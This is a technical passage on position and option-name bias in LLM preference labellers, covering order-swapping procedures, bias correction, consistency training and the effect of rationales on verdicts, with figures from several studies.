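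Order also affects Haiku's choices on text other than summaries. Cai and colleagues queried 21 labellers in both orders on three collections of human-labelled pairs, producing more than 410,000 judgments. On the largest collection, Chatbot Arena, which consists of users' conversations with chatbots, the five labellers whose choices changed most often with the order were Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral-Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. One of these models has 1.5 billion parameters and another has 30 billion, so size alone is a poor guide to how often a labeller's choices will change with the order.

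Puech and colleagues measured the separate leans towards position and name using gpt-6-luna with reasoning switched off. The model role-played students with written profiles and chose between answers from tutors with different teaching styles. They sampled the model's choice four times for each of the four prompts per pair and converted the counts to log-odds. The study covered five groups of simulated students and used almost 2.45 million prompts in all.

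Across the five groups, the model favoured the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 on the log-odds scale, and the name "A" by 0.13 to 0.23. The two biases point the same way, so an ordinary swap test would have measured their sum, between 0.46 and 0.61. On an evenly matched pair, that would give the first answer a 61% to 65% chance of winning. The name accounts for a fifth to a half of the sum. These figures may be too low, because four samples cannot capture a strong preference. Even when all four agreed, the method recorded a probability of only 0.9.

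The average leans are modest, but the order had a larger effect on individual pairs. The log-odds correlated at 0.89 to 0.90 when Puech and colleagues swapped the names, but at only 0.65 to 0.72 when they swapped the order. A constant b would shift all the log-odds equally and, apart from the effect of the cap at 0.9, leave the correlation almost unchanged. Random sampling explains little of the gap, since splitting each prompt's four answers into halves gave nearly identical results. Most of the disagreement between orders must therefore come from effects that differ from pair to pair. All four prompts favoured the same answer on only 54% to 55% of the pairs.

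The studies differ too much in their tasks, answer options and pairs to rank all these labellers together, but they show that position bias remains large in some recent models and that its direction varies. For example, Haiku strongly favoured the second response, while gpt-6-luna leaned towards the first. The figures don't show how the newest flagship models behave, particularly when they reason before answering, because a rationale can change the bias.

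### Possible causes inside the model

Causal attention is one of two features of the usual language model architecture that make the order of the responses matter. Each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The model therefore processes the first response without any information from the second, but can compare the second with the first. Swapping the responses changes the model's internal representations of both.

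The second feature is positional encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position. Many models encode the distance between tokens, which affects how strongly one token attends to another. The second response is closer than the first to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses between "1" and "2", so the model would process the two responses differently even if their text were the same.

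These features explain how a bias can arise, but not its direction. The second response might benefit from being closer to the end of the prompt, while the first might benefit from serving as the standard of comparison. The largest PaLM 2 model was biased towards the first response and the two smaller ones towards the second. If all three use causal attention, as nearly all language models do, then causal attention alone cannot determine the direction. Differences in size and training presumably matter as well.

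Option-name bias needs a different explanation, because it persists when the order stays the same. One plausible explanation is that "A" follows questions more often than "B" does in the training text, so the model may start with a higher probability for "A" whatever the responses contain.

A developer can look for both leans by putting the same response in both places. The quality difference d is then zero, so any preference is due to position or name. To test the architectural explanation directly, the developer can alter the attention pattern and position information so that the model treats both responses alike. If the lean disappears while the names and the rest of the prompt stay the same, the architecture is a necessary part of the cause.

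## Swapping the order of the two responses

A developer who can't train position bias out of a labeller can still stop the bias from favouring one response in a pair, usually by varying which response comes first and combining the answers. There are several ways to combine them, and they give the reward model different labels.

### Four procedures

The procedure that uses the least compute queries the labeller once per pair. The developer picks the order at random, reads the preference probability for the response in first place, and converts it into the probability that a fixed response, X, is preferred. If X came second and the labeller gave the first response 0.62, X's probability is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

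To average probabilities, the developer shows the model the pair twice, once with response X first and once with X second, converts each result into the probability that X is better, and takes the mean. Lee and colleagues used this procedure.

The developer can also average the same two probabilities as log-odds, by converting each one to log-odds, taking the mean, and applying the sigmoid function to get back a probability. Puech and colleagues combined the results of their four prompts per pair this way.

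Comparing verdicts works even when the labeller returns only text. The developer queries the pair in both orders, and if the labeller picks the same response both times, that response wins. Otherwise the developer records a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, or discards the pair.

Suppose the quality difference d is 0.5 in favour of X and the bias b towards the first response is 1.0, both in log-odds. Without the bias, the labeller would give X a probability of 0.62. With it, the probability rises to 0.82 when X comes first (log-odds of 1.5) and falls to 0.38 when X comes second (log-odds of −0.5).

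| Procedure | Queries | Label for X |
|---|---|---|
| One query in random order | 1 | 0.82 or 0.38, with equal chance |
| Averaged probabilities | 2 | 0.60 |
| Averaged log-odds | 2 | 0.62 |
| Compared verdicts | 2 | tie (0.5, or no label) |

Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.62 exactly, because the bias adds 1.0 in one order and subtracts 1.0 in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives a slightly lower result. The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so the bias adds only 0.20 to X's probability when X comes first but subtracts 0.24 when X comes second.

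Comparing verdicts loses the preference altogether. If b is constant, it gives a tie whenever the quality difference is smaller than the bias. With b = 1.0, every pair with an unbiased preference between 0.27 and 0.73 is a tie. On the SummEval pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, comparing Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts would probably give a winner on only about one pair in ten. Discarding the rest would leave mostly easy pairs, so the reward model would be trained on few of the close comparisons that it will have to judge.

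Graded verdicts keep more of the information. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), judges compared a candidate response with a fixed reference response and chose one of five verdicts, scored from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Half the difference between the two orders' scores gives the preference for the candidate, and half the sum gives the bias towards the first place. According to the paper, this arithmetic becomes distorted near the ends of the scale. For example, a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 1.0 should give scores of 2.5 with the candidate first and −0.5 with it second, but the scale stops at 2, so the calculation gives a preference of 1.25 and a bias of 0.75.

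### When one reading is extreme

Averaging the two probabilities always favours the same response as averaging their log-odds. The mean probability is above 0.5 exactly when the first probability exceeds one minus the second, which is also when the two log-odds have a positive sum. A developer therefore can't use agreement with human choices to decide which average is better, because agreement depends only on which response wins.

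Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds can still give preferences of very different strength. Suppose that X gets a probability of 0.99 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The mean probability is 0.65. The log-odds are 4.60 and −0.85, and their mean of 1.87 corresponds to a probability of 0.87.

The gap arises because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. If the first reading were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the mean probability would still be 0.65, but the log-odds average would rise from 0.87 to 0.95. A reading of exactly 1 would make the log-odds infinite. Averaging log-odds therefore makes the result depend heavily on the last decimal places of a confident reading, which may carry little information.

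We can't tell from the two readings alone which average is closer to the truth. A quality difference of 1.87 and a bias of 2.72 would produce these readings, and 0.87 would then be the right label. But if the labeller is simply overconfident when X comes first, 0.65 may be closer.

Puech and colleagues kept their log-odds finite by smoothing. If n of a prompt's four sampled choices were "A", they used

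log((n + 0.5)/(4 − n + 0.5))

This formula caps their probabilities at 0.9. Capping the 0.99 reading at 0.9 would lower the example's log-odds average from 0.87 to 0.66. The cap matters as much here as the choice between the two averages, so a developer should set it by testing the resulting labels against human judgments.

Cai and colleagues describe a different weakness of averaged probabilities. A reward model gives each response one score, so the gap between X and Z must equal the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z. Averaged probabilities generally don't fit this pattern when the labeller has position bias. With b = 3, a quality difference of 1 produces an averaged probability with log-odds of 0.20, while a difference of 2 produces 0.54, more than twice as much. With b = 1, the figures are 0.80 and 1.67, so the mismatch matters mainly for strongly biased labellers.

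### Order effects that survive the swap

Swapping removes an effect completely only if it helps the first response equally in both orders. The size of the effect can vary from pair to pair. Some effects don't reverse exactly when the responses change places. In the kitten pair, Summary 1 names a parasite that the post never names. A labeller might detect this error only when Summary 1 comes second, after a summary without that detail. Averaging then combines a judgment that takes the error into account with one that misses it.

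To put this in symbols, let the order add u to X's log-odds when X comes first and take away v when it comes second. The average is

d + (u − v)/2

If the bias is constant, u = v and the second term vanishes. If u and v differ, the remaining term looks like a difference in quality, and no calculation on the two readings can separate it from a real one.

Puech and colleagues estimated how much of this disagreement remained in their combined scores by fitting the two orders separately. Scores for a student's general preferences among tutors reached 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means perfectly repeatable, but scores for how those preferences changed from question to question reached only 0.82 to 0.87. Disagreements between orders partly cancel over a session of 24 questions but have much less chance to do so on a single question, which is closer to the case of labeling a single pair.

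### Merging before or after the verdict

Wang and colleagues tested whether to combine the two orders before or after choosing a verdict. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a rationale and then assigned probabilities to three options: A is better, B is better, or a tie. To combine the orders afterwards, the researchers took the most likely verdict from each order and treated opposite verdicts as a tie. To combine them beforehand, they averaged the two sets of probabilities and then took the most likely verdict. They repeated the test using the probability-weighted mean of the options instead of the most likely verdict.

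| Value used | Merged | Accuracy, RewardBench | Squared error, RewardBench | Accuracy, MT-Bench | Squared error, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely verdict | after | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Most likely verdict | before | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Mean | after | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
| Mean | before | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

The timing can affect accuracy only when the two orders give different verdicts, so the gain of 16.4 points on RewardBench came from pairs where Llama's verdict changed with the order. Its preference was usually stronger in the order where it chose the better response, and taking the verdicts first discarded this difference in strength.

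The higher accuracy came with a larger squared error. On a pair with a clear winner, a tie has a squared error of 0.25, while a named winner has an error of 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Naming a winner therefore reduces the average error only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time. If every changed pair went from a tie to a named winner, the RewardBench figures imply that about three-quarters of all pairs changed and that about 72% of the new winners were right, which is enough to raise accuracy but slightly too few to reduce squared error.

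Using the mean avoids most of this trade-off. It matches the best accuracy and has a lower error than either method that uses the most likely verdict, because it doesn't turn a weak preference into a certain one.

The benefit of merging first depends on the labeller. With only two options, merging first raised Llama's RewardBench accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% with a rationale, and from 58.9% to 68.6% without one. GPT-4o gained only 0.2 and 0.8 points. Both models date from 2024, but the reason for the difference still applies to newer ones. Merging first can add little accuracy if the labeller rarely changes its answer when the order is swapped. It could add much more for a labeller as order-sensitive as Claude Haiku 4.5, if its token probabilities are available.

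### When one query is enough

For soft labels, a single query in random order trains the reward model towards the same target as the average of two probabilities. The reason lies in the soft-label loss. For a given score gap Δ, the loss is a straight line in the label p, so the average loss for two labels equals the loss for their average:

½L(p₁) + ½L(p₂) = L((p₁ + p₂)/2)

The left side is the expected loss when the developer picks one of the two orders at random, and the right side is the loss when the developer queries both and averages the probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra for several labellers, where fitting one set of scores to all their probabilities gives the same result as fitting it to the averages.

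The average slope of the loss over the two labels also equals the slope for their average. The slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, where p is the label. In the worked example, while the two scores are still equal, the slope is 0.50 − 0.82 = −0.32 if X came first and 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12 if it came second. These average to −0.10, which is the slope for a label of 0.60. The target is therefore the average of the two probabilities, 0.60, rather than the 0.62 that comes from averaging their log-odds.

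Random order adds variance because each label is above or below the average of the two readings. The added variance is the square of half the gap between the readings, or 0.22² ≈ 0.048 in the example. This noise largely cancels over thousands of similar pairs, but less so if the dataset is small or if the developer trains for so many passes that the reward model memorises individual labels.

The argument fails when the developer rounds each reading to a hard label. In the example, 0.82 becomes 1 and 0.38 becomes 0, so random order produces an average label of 0.5. Averaging the two readings before rounding gives 0.60, which becomes 1. Random order therefore pushes the two scores together, while using both queries pushes them apart. If the bias b is constant and exceeds the quality difference, the order alone determines the rounded label from one query, and collecting more such labels doesn't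 help.

If the model samples its written verdicts from its own probabilities, X wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, so the average label is again 0.60. Each label is noisier than the probability itself, but the expected loss is correct. Sampling at temperature zero has the same effect as rounding.

### When the order follows the source

All of this assumes that the order is random. Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one and always shows the new model's response first. With b = 1.0 and responses of equal quality, the new model's response gets a preference probability of 0.73 on every pair. The reward model then learns to score the new model's responses 1.0 higher, which it can do by rewarding anything that distinguishes them, such as their length or formatting.

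Swapping the order in only a few pairs barely reduces position bias. The new model's average label is 0.71 when its response comes first in 95% of pairs and 0.62 when it comes first in 75%, and it reaches 0.50 only with an even split.

Cai and colleagues measured this harm in rankings of chatbots. They took the choices of five order-sensitive labellers on three collections of human-labelled comparisons, with the order swapped in only 5% of pairs. A ranking that pooled the labellers and ignored order predicted held-out human choices markedly worse than it did with a balanced order. Adding eight artificial labellers that chose purely by position made the pooled ranking worse still. It also worsened the results of the researchers' own method without a term for order, while the version with that term remained stable.

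These experiments ranked models, while a reward model scores individual responses, but the fault in the data is the same. To prevent it, the developer only has to randomise the order of the responses separately for each pair and record that order.

### Second orders or new pairs

A second query costs little, about $0.03 per pair at the 2023 prices in Lee and colleagues' estimate, or roughly $2,800 for a dataset of 92,000 comparisons. But the same money could pay for a first query on a new pair. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) point out that querying both orders removes position bias but may not be the best use of the calls.

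A developer with 2N queries can label N pairs in both orders or 2N pairs in one random order each. Let V be the variance of the labels around the reward model's best prediction when the developer averages both orders, and let h be half the gap between the two orders' labels on a typical pair. The average error variance is V/N for N pairs in both orders and (V + h²)/(2N) for 2N pairs in random order, so labeling new pairs is better when h² is smaller than V.

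In the worked example, h² is 0.048. If the labels scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.30, V is 0.09. Labelling new pairs then leaves a variance of 0.069/N, compared with 0.09/N for labelling the same pairs in the second order. With a strongly biased labeller that returns 0.99 and 0.10 for the two orders, h² is about 0.20 and new pairs leave 0.144/N, so labelling the second order is the better choice.

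This calculation applies to soft labels and ignores the cost of writing new responses, which may exceed the cost of labelling them. It also treats the errors on different pairs as independent. If the labeller makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, neither option corrects it.

Querying the second order can make little difference when each score combines many comparisons. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared political statements using Jev, a model that returns probabilities. Reversing the order changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one replication and 8.5% in another, whereas repeating 493 identical requests changed it on only 1.4%. Yet the statements' scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982. A developer who needs scores like these could skip the second query, but labels for individual pairs don't benefit from this averaging.

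A test set usually contains only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, so the second query for each pair adds little computation. The developer also needs both orders to measure the position bias.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A developer who knows b can correct a reading from a single order. In the worked example, the log-odds for X are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Subtracting 1.0 from the first reading or adding 1.0 to the second gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The simplest way to find b is to query a random sample of pairs in both orders and average the estimates.

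Other methods estimate the bias from the overall balance of choices. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) replaces each first-place probability p with

αp/(αp + 1 − p)

and sets α so that both places win equally often. This adds log α to the log-odds, so with a bias of 1.0 the right value is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. The method needs no human labels, but it does need a balanced order. If better responses usually came first, it would treat their quality as bias.

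Liusie and colleagues estimate the shift for one version of their model from the log-odds of the average first-place probability. They describe this as an approximation, and it can be much too small when most pairs have a clear winner. If the shift b is 1.0, and the first response is better by 3 on half the pairs and worse by 3 on the rest, the average first-place probability is 0.55 and the estimated shift is only 0.20.

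In DIAL, Cai and colleagues keep the constant b for each labeller and write d as the difference between the labeller's scores for two items. They fit the scores and biases together, finding the values that best explain all the recorded choices. In simulations where one item came first 75% of the time, the estimates of b improved steadily as the researchers added comparisons, while methods that ignored order still had a substantial error.

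The method works well for ranking because the same few items appear in many comparisons. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the items were 5 to 20 chatbots. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so the comparisons form no loops that would reveal the bias. The developer then has to query some pairs in both orders and assume that b is the same for the others.

That assumption is risky even for a single labeller. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the model favoured the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in one replication and showed almost no lean (0.003) in the other. The share of winners that changed with the order was nearly the same in both, so order still mattered in the second replication but didn't consistently favour one position. A single b would correct very little in that case. Developers should therefore estimate the bias separately for each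 task and prompt.

Correcting for position bias also does little for a labeller that has hardly any. *LCES* (2025) used comparisons between essays to predict human markers' scores, and measured agreement by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect. The correction raised kappa from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B on one set of essays. On another set, it raised kappa from 0.649 to 0.653 for GPT-4o and lowered it from 0.633 to 0.630 for GPT-4o-mini.

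Qian and colleagues also fit a separate number for each labeller, but theirs measures reliability. They divide the difference between two items' scores by this number, so an inconsistent labeller has less influence on the final ranking. Division can make a preference weaker or stronger, but it can't represent a bias towards the item shown first, so the researchers average the probabilities from both orders before they fit the model. On SummEval, with eight small open models as labellers, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.494 to 0.505 when reliability could vary by labeller.

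### More than two options

Two responses have only two possible orders, but five have 120. A developer can balance the positions without trying every order by rotating the list. With responses 1, 2 and 3, the orders 123, 231 and 312 put each response in each place once. But rotation keeps most neighbours in the same order, so 2 comes right after 1 in two of the three lists, and 1 never comes right after 2. Adding the reversed lists, 321, 132 and 213, makes both equally frequent.

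*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to a related problem. Its judges scored one text at a time by choosing from a list of score descriptions, and the researchers changed the order of the list. For a five-point scale they used ten orders, the five rotations and their reversals, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%.

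Exactly balancing the orders made little difference. Across six open models and two datasets with human scores, ten random orders were statistically indistinguishable from ten balanced ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Balanced orders did better than ten readings in the standard order in 8 of the 12, mostly with strongly biased judges. The largest gain in correlation with human scores was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging over different orders, since random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

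For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. A developer with several options can therefore use three to five random orders instead of the exact design.

When a labeller ranks several responses in one query, a single random order may be enough if the bias is weak. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the judge ranked responses from five models, shown in a new random order on each call. Across 15,000 rankings, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the prompt. With no bias, it would be 20%.

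### Training a labeller to be consistent

A developer with enough computing power can also train the labeller. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *J1*, using reinforcement learning on two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They first built 22,000 pairs of responses in which they knew the better one. In 5,000 pairs, which answered mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The other 17,000 answered prompts from chatbot users, and a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt.

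During training, both orders of each pair appeared in the same batch, and the model wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each. The consistency reward was 1 if both verdicts were correct and 0 otherwise, so choosing the wrong response in both orders earned none.

The consistency reward penalises position bias more than an ordinary reward for correct verdicts does. A labeller that always picks the first response is right in one order of every pair, so it earns half the ordinary reward but none of the consistency reward. The consistency reward can also differ between labellers with the same average accuracy. If errors in the two orders are independent, a labeller that is right 70% of the time in each order earns 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on average, while one that is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

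Whitehouse and colleagues tested the models on two sets of difficult pairs, JudgeBench (350 pairs) and FollowBenchEval (205 pairs). They counted a pair as correct only if the verdict was right in both orders, so guessing independently in each order would score 25%. EvalPlanner is an earlier method that used the same training pairs with DPO.

| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 32.3% | 30.2% |
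| EvalPlanner 8B | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| J1 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 70B, before training | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| J1 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% | 71.7% |

Both J1 models improved clearly on their starting points, but the scores combine accuracy with consistency, so a model that learns to solve more problems will score higher even if its position bias stays the same. The comparison with EvalPlanner is better controlled because the training pairs were identical, but at 70 billion parameters the JudgeBench gap is only 12 pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, beat both without J1's training.

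The 70-billion-parameter J1 still failed to give two correct verdicts on 40% of the JudgeBench pairs, so its users have reason to keep randomising or swapping the order. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each response in a separate query, which avoids position bias but doesn't compare the responses directly.

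## Asking for a rationale before the verdict

A labeller that answers with a single token has to compare two responses without writing anything down. The developer can instead ask it to write out the comparison before giving its verdict. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which works well on multi-step problems such as arithmetic, but its value for comparing responses is less clear.

### Write first, then score

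Lee and colleagues split the query into two steps. In the first, they replaced the ending "Preferred Summary=" with an instruction to consider the four axes of the detailed preamble and explain which summary is better, followed by the word "Rationale:". The labeller then generated up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. In the second step, they joined the original prompt, the rationale and the usual ending, so that the labeller's own comparison was part of the prompt, and calculated the preference probability as before. They ran both steps with the summaries in each order, so every pair has two rationales.

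In the 2023 cost estimate, a rationale of average length (61 tokens) adds about 0.4 cents to a query whose prompt costs 2.5 cents. The estimate counts the prompt once, but the second step sends it again, so the real increase depends on how the provider charges for repeated text.

For the kitten pair, the labeller began its rationale by stating that Summary 1 was better, then called it coherent and accurate, with good coverage. The labeller had instructions to check accuracy and wrote a sentence about it, but missed the one error that mattered, which was that the summary names a parasite the post doesn't name.

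### Why the verdict has to come last

Each token a language model writes depends only on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, its probability depends on the prompt alone, and no later explanation can change it. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), models rated the truthfulness of statements from 0 to 100. The paper gives the same reason for delaying the score in the prompt, since a model that has already committed to a score will probably write an explanation to match. Wang and colleagues add that an explanation written after the verdict does not cover the case for the other option. They suggest having the model write several explanations, each following a different verdict.

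The output format determines whether the model writes the rationale or the score first, even when the instructions give a different order. One prompt in *BoRP* (2026), labelled "Score-then-Reason", tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required format puts the score first. A developer could easily write such a prompt by accident. The mistake matters less with a model that reasons at length before its visible answer, because that reasoning still precedes the score.

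A labeller can also reverse the intended order by opening its rationale with the verdict, as it did in the kittens example. The rest of the rationale then defends a choice the labeller has already stated. Lee and colleagues' helpfulness prompt guards against this by asking the labeller to discuss each response, explain which is better, and only then choose. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this wording helped.

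Direct comparisons of the two orders give mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) had models rate conversations and got better results on 85% of the evaluation metrics when the analysis came before the rating. When the rating came first, it didn't always match the reasons that followed. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had models score 25 sets of flawed dialogues. In one output format, GPT-4's average score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

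*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found the opposite in a model trained to grade essays and explain its grades. The model was consistently more accurate when it gave the grade first, and its explanations were better too. A larger model had written the training explanations from known scores, so they justified grades that were already decided. That may be why writing an explanation first didn't help the smaller model choose a grade.

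Earlier text in the output can also make the model's judgments less accurate. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries on four qualities in a single output. The coherence score matched expert ratings less well when it came later in the output, apparently because the preceding scores had influenced it. A rationale written before the verdict can likewise improve the verdict or make it worse.

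### Small gains on three tasks

The table shows how many percentage points a rationale added to the largest PaLM 2's agreement with human choices. Each row compares prompts with the same preamble and number of worked examples.

| Preamble | Worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Detailed | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Detailed | 1 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
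| Detailed | 2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.4 |

Most of these differences are no larger than the sampling error of a single agreement figure. The prompts ran on the same pairs, however, so the error in a difference depends on how many choices the rationale changed. If it changed a share c of the choices on n pairs, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(c/n)

With 3,500 pairs, a gain of 1.4 points exceeds this margin only if the rationale changed fewer than about 18% of the choices. That share can't be calculated from Lee and colleagues' agreement figures.

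The three gains with the bare question are more convincing together. They average 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points even if we treat every run as a separate sample, so a small benefit is likely. With the detailed criteria and no examples, the average gain is only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The criteria may already prompt the labeller to make the comparison it would otherwise make in the rationale, but nobody tested this.

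The 2.4-point loss on harmlessness also exceeds its margin. The worked examples in that row included rationales too, so the format of the examples may have contributed to it.

Lee and colleagues print one rationale in which the labeller misreads a summary. The post's author feels insecure because his girlfriend has not started college yet and might meet someone else there. Summary 1 attributes the insecurity to a "lack of college graduation". In its rationale, the labeller rejected this summary as inaccurate for stating that the girlfriend has graduated, which is nearly the opposite of what the summary says.

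With one worked example in the prompt, the labeller wrote separate notes on each summary, avoided this mistake and still rated Summary 2 higher, so the false reason probably didn't change the label here. On a closer pair it could, because the prompt for the second step includes the false statement.

### Answer format and model size

Wang and colleagues found that rationales often lowered accuracy. They asked their four labellers for a brief explanation before the answer in each of the three formats described earlier: separate scores, joint scores and a direct choice. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding a rationale, with RewardBench first and MT-Bench second. All figures use the probability-weighted mean of the possible answers.

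| Labeller | One response scored per query | Both scored in one query | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.6 / +0.4 | −0.5 / −0.5 | −1.9 / +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 / −2.8 | −4.7 / +1.1 | +5.6 / +3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −8.3 / −11.4 | −2.9 / −0.4 | +4.8 / +8.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | −10.6 / −9.5 | −0.3 / −2.6 | +20.9 / +42.0 |

The labellers did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two scoring formats, counting the four RewardBench categories separately. The comparisons share models and prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent experiments. Still, the losses for small models scoring one response at a time are too large and too regular to be noise. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to sharpening, the narrowing of the labeller's probabilities once it has written one line of argument.

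Small models choosing directly show the opposite pattern. Without a rationale, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the missing reasoning can't fully explain the drop. Llama's loss of 3.5 points and Mistral's loss of 8.0 better indicate how much a rationale helps a small labeller.

Wang and colleagues think direct comparison needs a more capable model, so they expect a small one to gain more from the reasoning than it loses from the sharpening. They also regard scoring both responses in one query as a short reasoning step. Consistent with this, all three small models were more accurate on both test sets when they scored the two responses together without a rationale than when they chose directly with one. Mistral scored 71.0% against 63.9% on RewardBench and 80.4% against 73.5% on MT-Bench. A developer with a small labeller can therefore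 get the benefit of reasoning by asking for only two scores.

The effect of a rationale depended more on the judging format than on the subject of the pair. On the same mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, a rationale raised Llama's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when the model chose directly between the two responses, but lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% when the model scored each response alone.

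These results come from 2024 models and a single rationale prompt for each format. Wang and colleagues didn't try to improve the prompts, and asking for a brief explanation may not produce a model's best reasoning.

### Larger swings when the order changes

Writing a rationale first could reduce a labeller's position bias, or it could produce a justification for whichever response the order already favours. To see which happens, Wang and colleagues presented each pair of responses in both orders and measured the gap between the resulting preference probabilities. They averaged the absolute gap and also the squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight.

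When GPT-4o chose between two options on RewardBench, the average gap was almost the same with a rationale (0.086) as without (0.087), but the average squared gap was 0.083 with a rationale and only 0.037 without. The average gap and the average squared gap can be nearly equal only if almost every gap is close to 0 or 1. With a rationale, GPT-4o was therefore almost certain of opposite winners in the two orders on roughly 8% of the pairs. Without a rationale, the disagreement between orders consisted of smaller shifts spread over more pairs.

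This makes order swapping less informative. If the two readings for X are 0.99 and 0.02, their average is about 0.50, which shows almost no preference. Readings of 0.80 and 0.45 average 0.63, which still favours X. In every pairwise format in the study, leaving out the rationale reduced the squared gap for both GPT-4o and Llama, even where it increased the average gap.

Rationales also produced more contradictions between pairs. Llama sometimes preferred X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. With the two orders averaged, this happened in 4.0% of triplets with a rationale and 2.3% without. A reward model can't reproduce such a cycle, because it gives each response a single score.

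*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the opposite effect on consistency. One of its measures is how often a judge, choosing directly between two responses, picks the one it also scores higher when rating each separately. Removing the explanation made the judges' results worse across much of the test, on both the easier and the harder questions. The two results can both be true, because a slip from 0.51 to 0.49 and a reversal from 0.99 to 0.01 each count as one changed choice. Rationales could therefore reduce the number of changes while making the remaining ones more extreme. For developers who use soft labels, the size of the changes in probability matters as well as the number of changed verdicts.

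### Several criteria, ties and unreadable answers

A broader test with newer models found little overall benefit from rationales. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judge models then did the same task with and without rationales, answering the five questions either in one query or in separate queries. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies A, B and ties, with equal weight for each answer regardless of how often it occurs.

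Rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when the judge answered all five questions together and lowered it by 1.5 points when it answered them separately. Most of the gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, three small models that often failed to give a readable answer. These three gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of valid verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The averages imply that the other nine judges lost about half a point, and six of the nine did worse with rationales. Rationales may therefore raise a small model's score partly by improving its formatting rather than its judgment. A developer can check this by calculating agreement only on pairs where both prompts produced a valid verdict.

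The effect also varied by criterion. In separate queries, rationales reduced performance by 4.6 points on truthfulness, 1.7 on safety and 1.3 on relevance, but barely changed it on naturalness (+0.1) or overall quality (+0.3). The loss on truthfulness is surprising, because one would expect an explanation to help most when the judge has facts to check. Ties may explain the loss. People saw no difference in truthfulness on 72% of the pairs, and the judges already called too few ties. A model that has to write about the difference between two responses may be more likely to find one. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

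The rationales made almost no difference on overall quality, the criterion closest to an ordinary preference label. Gains or losses of a few tenths of a point mean little, because each label came from one annotator, with a second person reviewing it, and each judge answered once per prompt.

### Judges trained to reason

The rationales discussed so far came from models prompted to explain themselves. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such a model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and a 61-token rationale is too short for that. Many of these models can run with the reasoning switched on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes.

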